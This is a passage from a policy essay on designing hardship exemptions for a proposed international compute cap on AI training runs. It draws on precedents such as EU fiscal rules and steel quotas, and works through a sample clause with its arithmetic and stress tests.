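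A party that borrows from next year's share to get through a bad year may be in worse trouble when the smaller share arrives, and it may leave instead of repaying. Canada, which was far above its Kyoto target, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and it never made up the excess. A regulator can reduce this risk by limiting how much a party may borrow and by taking a deposit.

Charging money for relief has the opposite drawback. Under a compute cap, it would favor the leading developer, which can pay the most and probably needs relief the least. Repayment is therefore a better condition for a developer with a temporary problem, provided the developer also has to prove the problem. Neither condition makes sense when a share was too small from the start because the formula was a poor fit, as with Peine-Salzgitter's steel quota.

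### Proof and published reasons

The applicant should have to prove its hardship, because it holds the financial records. As much of the evidence as possible should be public, so that competitors can challenge weak claims. They could rarely do this while EPA kept refineries' petitions confidential. Publishing the reasons for each decision also makes it harder for an authority to relax its standard gradually over a series of similar cases.

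AI developers would object that applying for an exemption could reveal what they plan to train. The authority could publish the ground for each claim, the amount requested and the reasons for its decision, and let only an independent auditor see the detailed accounts. Competitors would get less information than they wanted, but they could still dispute an implausible claim.

An escape clause works better if it measures claims with figures that already exist for other purposes. The European Commission counts defence spending by an established category in national accounts, so a finance ministry can't simply relabel a road as defence. It also determines the amount of relief only after the spending figures are in. This protects the Commission from optimistic forecasts, but it works only because a government can make up for overspending later. A regulator can't wait until after a dangerous training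 run to check it, because the model would already exist.

### Who decides, and by what majority?

If the parties vote on one another's claims, those that have already received relief may be generous to the next applicant. In the EU, the Commission assesses each request for the national clause, and the Council may then approve it by a qualified majority, normally at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65 percent of the population. The 19 countries that already have relief represent more than 70 percent of the population, so they could approve a request even if the other eight opposed it.

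Rivals may also judge an application too harshly. If the United States and China were a treaty's only members, excluding the applicant from the vote would leave its rival to decide alone. An independent panel avoids both problems, although governments will fight over who sits on it.

The size of the majority that such a panel requires affects how often it grants invalid claims and how often it rejects valid ones. Suppose each of five members judges a claim correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others.

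| Votes needed | True claims approved | False claims approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.7% |

Requiring a fourth vote prevents nearly nine tenths of wrongful approvals, but the panel then rejects a quarter of true claims. That trade-off is worthwhile if a mistaken grant could cause a catastrophe, but not if it would only add a few tonnes of steel. Real panel members see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so a larger majority would help less than these figures suggest.

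### End dates and appeals

Relief should end on a fixed date unless the authority renews it, so that a party that wants more time has to make its case. The drafters should also specify what must happen by that date. The EU's relief runs to 2028, but it also covers military equipment delivered later if the government signed the contract in time. A developer could similarly start a six-month training run on the last day of its exemption. Requiring the run to finish by the end date would prevent this.

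If the clause also has a waiting period like the one for WTO safeguards, the authority could allow a second claim during that period but on harsher terms, such as a larger majority and double repayment. A party that suffered two emergencies in a row would then still have a lawful escape.

Appeals correct mistakes, but often too late, as Peine-Salzgitter found when it won its case after the steel quotas had ended. Short deadlines would help, and so would a fund from which a court could award compensation. Competitors should also be able to appeal, because if only applicants can, officials will have more to fear from refusing relief than from granting it.

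Even a court that knows little about AI research can ask whether the official reasons support the amount, as the International Court of Justice did with Japanese whaling. A court should not be able to let a disputed training run go ahead during the case, because it could not undo the run if the developer lost.

### A clause for a compute cap

The following clause is the author's own, and no government or company has proposed it. Ten developers share a yearly total of 1,000 units, each worth 10²³ FLOP. Each developer receives 95 units, and the authority holds the other 50 in reserve. Separately, nobody may use more than 100 units, or 10²⁵ FLOP, on a single training run. This limit is the danger threshold, set at the level above which Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training.

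1. A developer may claim hardship if audited accounts show that the cap costs it at least 10 percent of its revenue. It receives extra units only if its loss is also at least three times the median developer's.
2. All claims are due on the same day each year. The authority publishes them, gives competitors 30 days to object, and has an independent panel decide them together and publish its reasons.
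3. Extra units come only from the reserve. If the panel approves more than the reserve contains, it scales every claim down in the same proportion. Unused units lapse.
4. Over the next two years, the developer gives up 1.3 units for each extra unit, and the other developers share them.
5. Relief lasts a year, and the developer may not claim again for the following two years.
6. If six or more developers prove a loss of at least 10 percent, the panel grants no individual relief. The authority must instead decide within 60 days whether to change the cap for everyone.
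7. No claim can authorize a run above the danger threshold.
8. Any developer may appeal. A court may send a decision back or award money, but it may not award compute.

Suppose three developers prove that they need 20, 25 and 40 units. Their claims total 85 units, but the reserve holds 50, so each receives 50/85 of its claim, or 11.8, 14.7 and 23.5 units. Total computation stays within 1,000 units. The panel has to check how much each developer needs before it scales the claims down. If the third developer could ask for 80 units instead of 40 without proving its need, it would receive 32, and the other two would get only 8 and 10.

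In the first rule, the absolute test counts how many developers are in trouble, and the relative test picks out those whose trouble is unusual. In a general slump, six or seven developers might pass the absolute test, and whoever sets the cap would then review it. Developers could not force a review just by filing weak claims, because only proven losses count toward the six. The review might also leave the cap unchanged.

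With 23.5 extra units, the third developer has 118.5, enough for a run above the danger threshold, but the seventh rule prohibits such a run. The rule applies even to a developer that would otherwise go bankrupt, because a developer's finances don't affect how dangerous the run is. The authority can instead offer it money from a levy on all developers, more time to return borrowed units, or a larger share to use on smaller runs. Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so the authority will need to move the threshold as evidence improves. It should do so through a separate procedure that doesn't consider hardship.

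### Three tests of the clause

Suppose the third developer has invented its losses. If the panel believes it, total computation still doesn't rise, but the two honest developers lose 8.2 and 10.3 units they would otherwise have received. They therefore have good reason to look for errors in its claim during the 30 days. They are probably most likely to find them in the estimate of lost revenue, which depends on a guess about what the developer would have earned without the cap. If nobody finds the fraud, the developer still has to give up 30.6 units over the next two years. That may not deter a company in a close race, which could value a unit this year at far more than 1.3 units later. The authority would need to add heavy fines for false accounts.

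The clause as written handles emergencies badly, because the next date for claims may be months away. Suppose attackers find a flaw in a widely used model, and its developer needs 15 units immediately to retrain it but has used up its share. A ninth rule could let the developer borrow up to 20 units from its own share for the next year and guarantee an answer to its request within three days. The current year's total might rise to 1,020 units, but the next year's would fall by at least as much.

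Someone other than the developer should declare the emergency. CARB's January proposal included a limited exemption of this kind, for power generation during a state of emergency. If the repair required a run above the danger threshold, the developer would have to take the model out of service instead, and the authority could cover part of the developer's losses.

**A rival's breach.** Suppose one developer uses 125 units instead of its share of 95, all in runs below the danger threshold. The authority should take 39 units from the offender's next share, 1.3 for each excess unit. It would cancel 30 of them to make up for the excess and give one to each of the other nine developers. The breach should not entitle those nine to exceed their own shares, because one excess would then become ten.

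A secret run of 150 units would be much worse, and no rule about shares could repair the damage. Letting the other developers do the same would add nine more dangerous runs. The authority would need separate powers to inspect the offender's data centres and lock away the model.

If the rival were in a country outside the agreement, the authority would have no such powers. Several developers might then lose enough customers to trigger a review under the sixth rule. The review could raise everyone's share for smaller runs, but if the rival kept training above the threshold, the member governments would have to decide whether to stay in the agreement.
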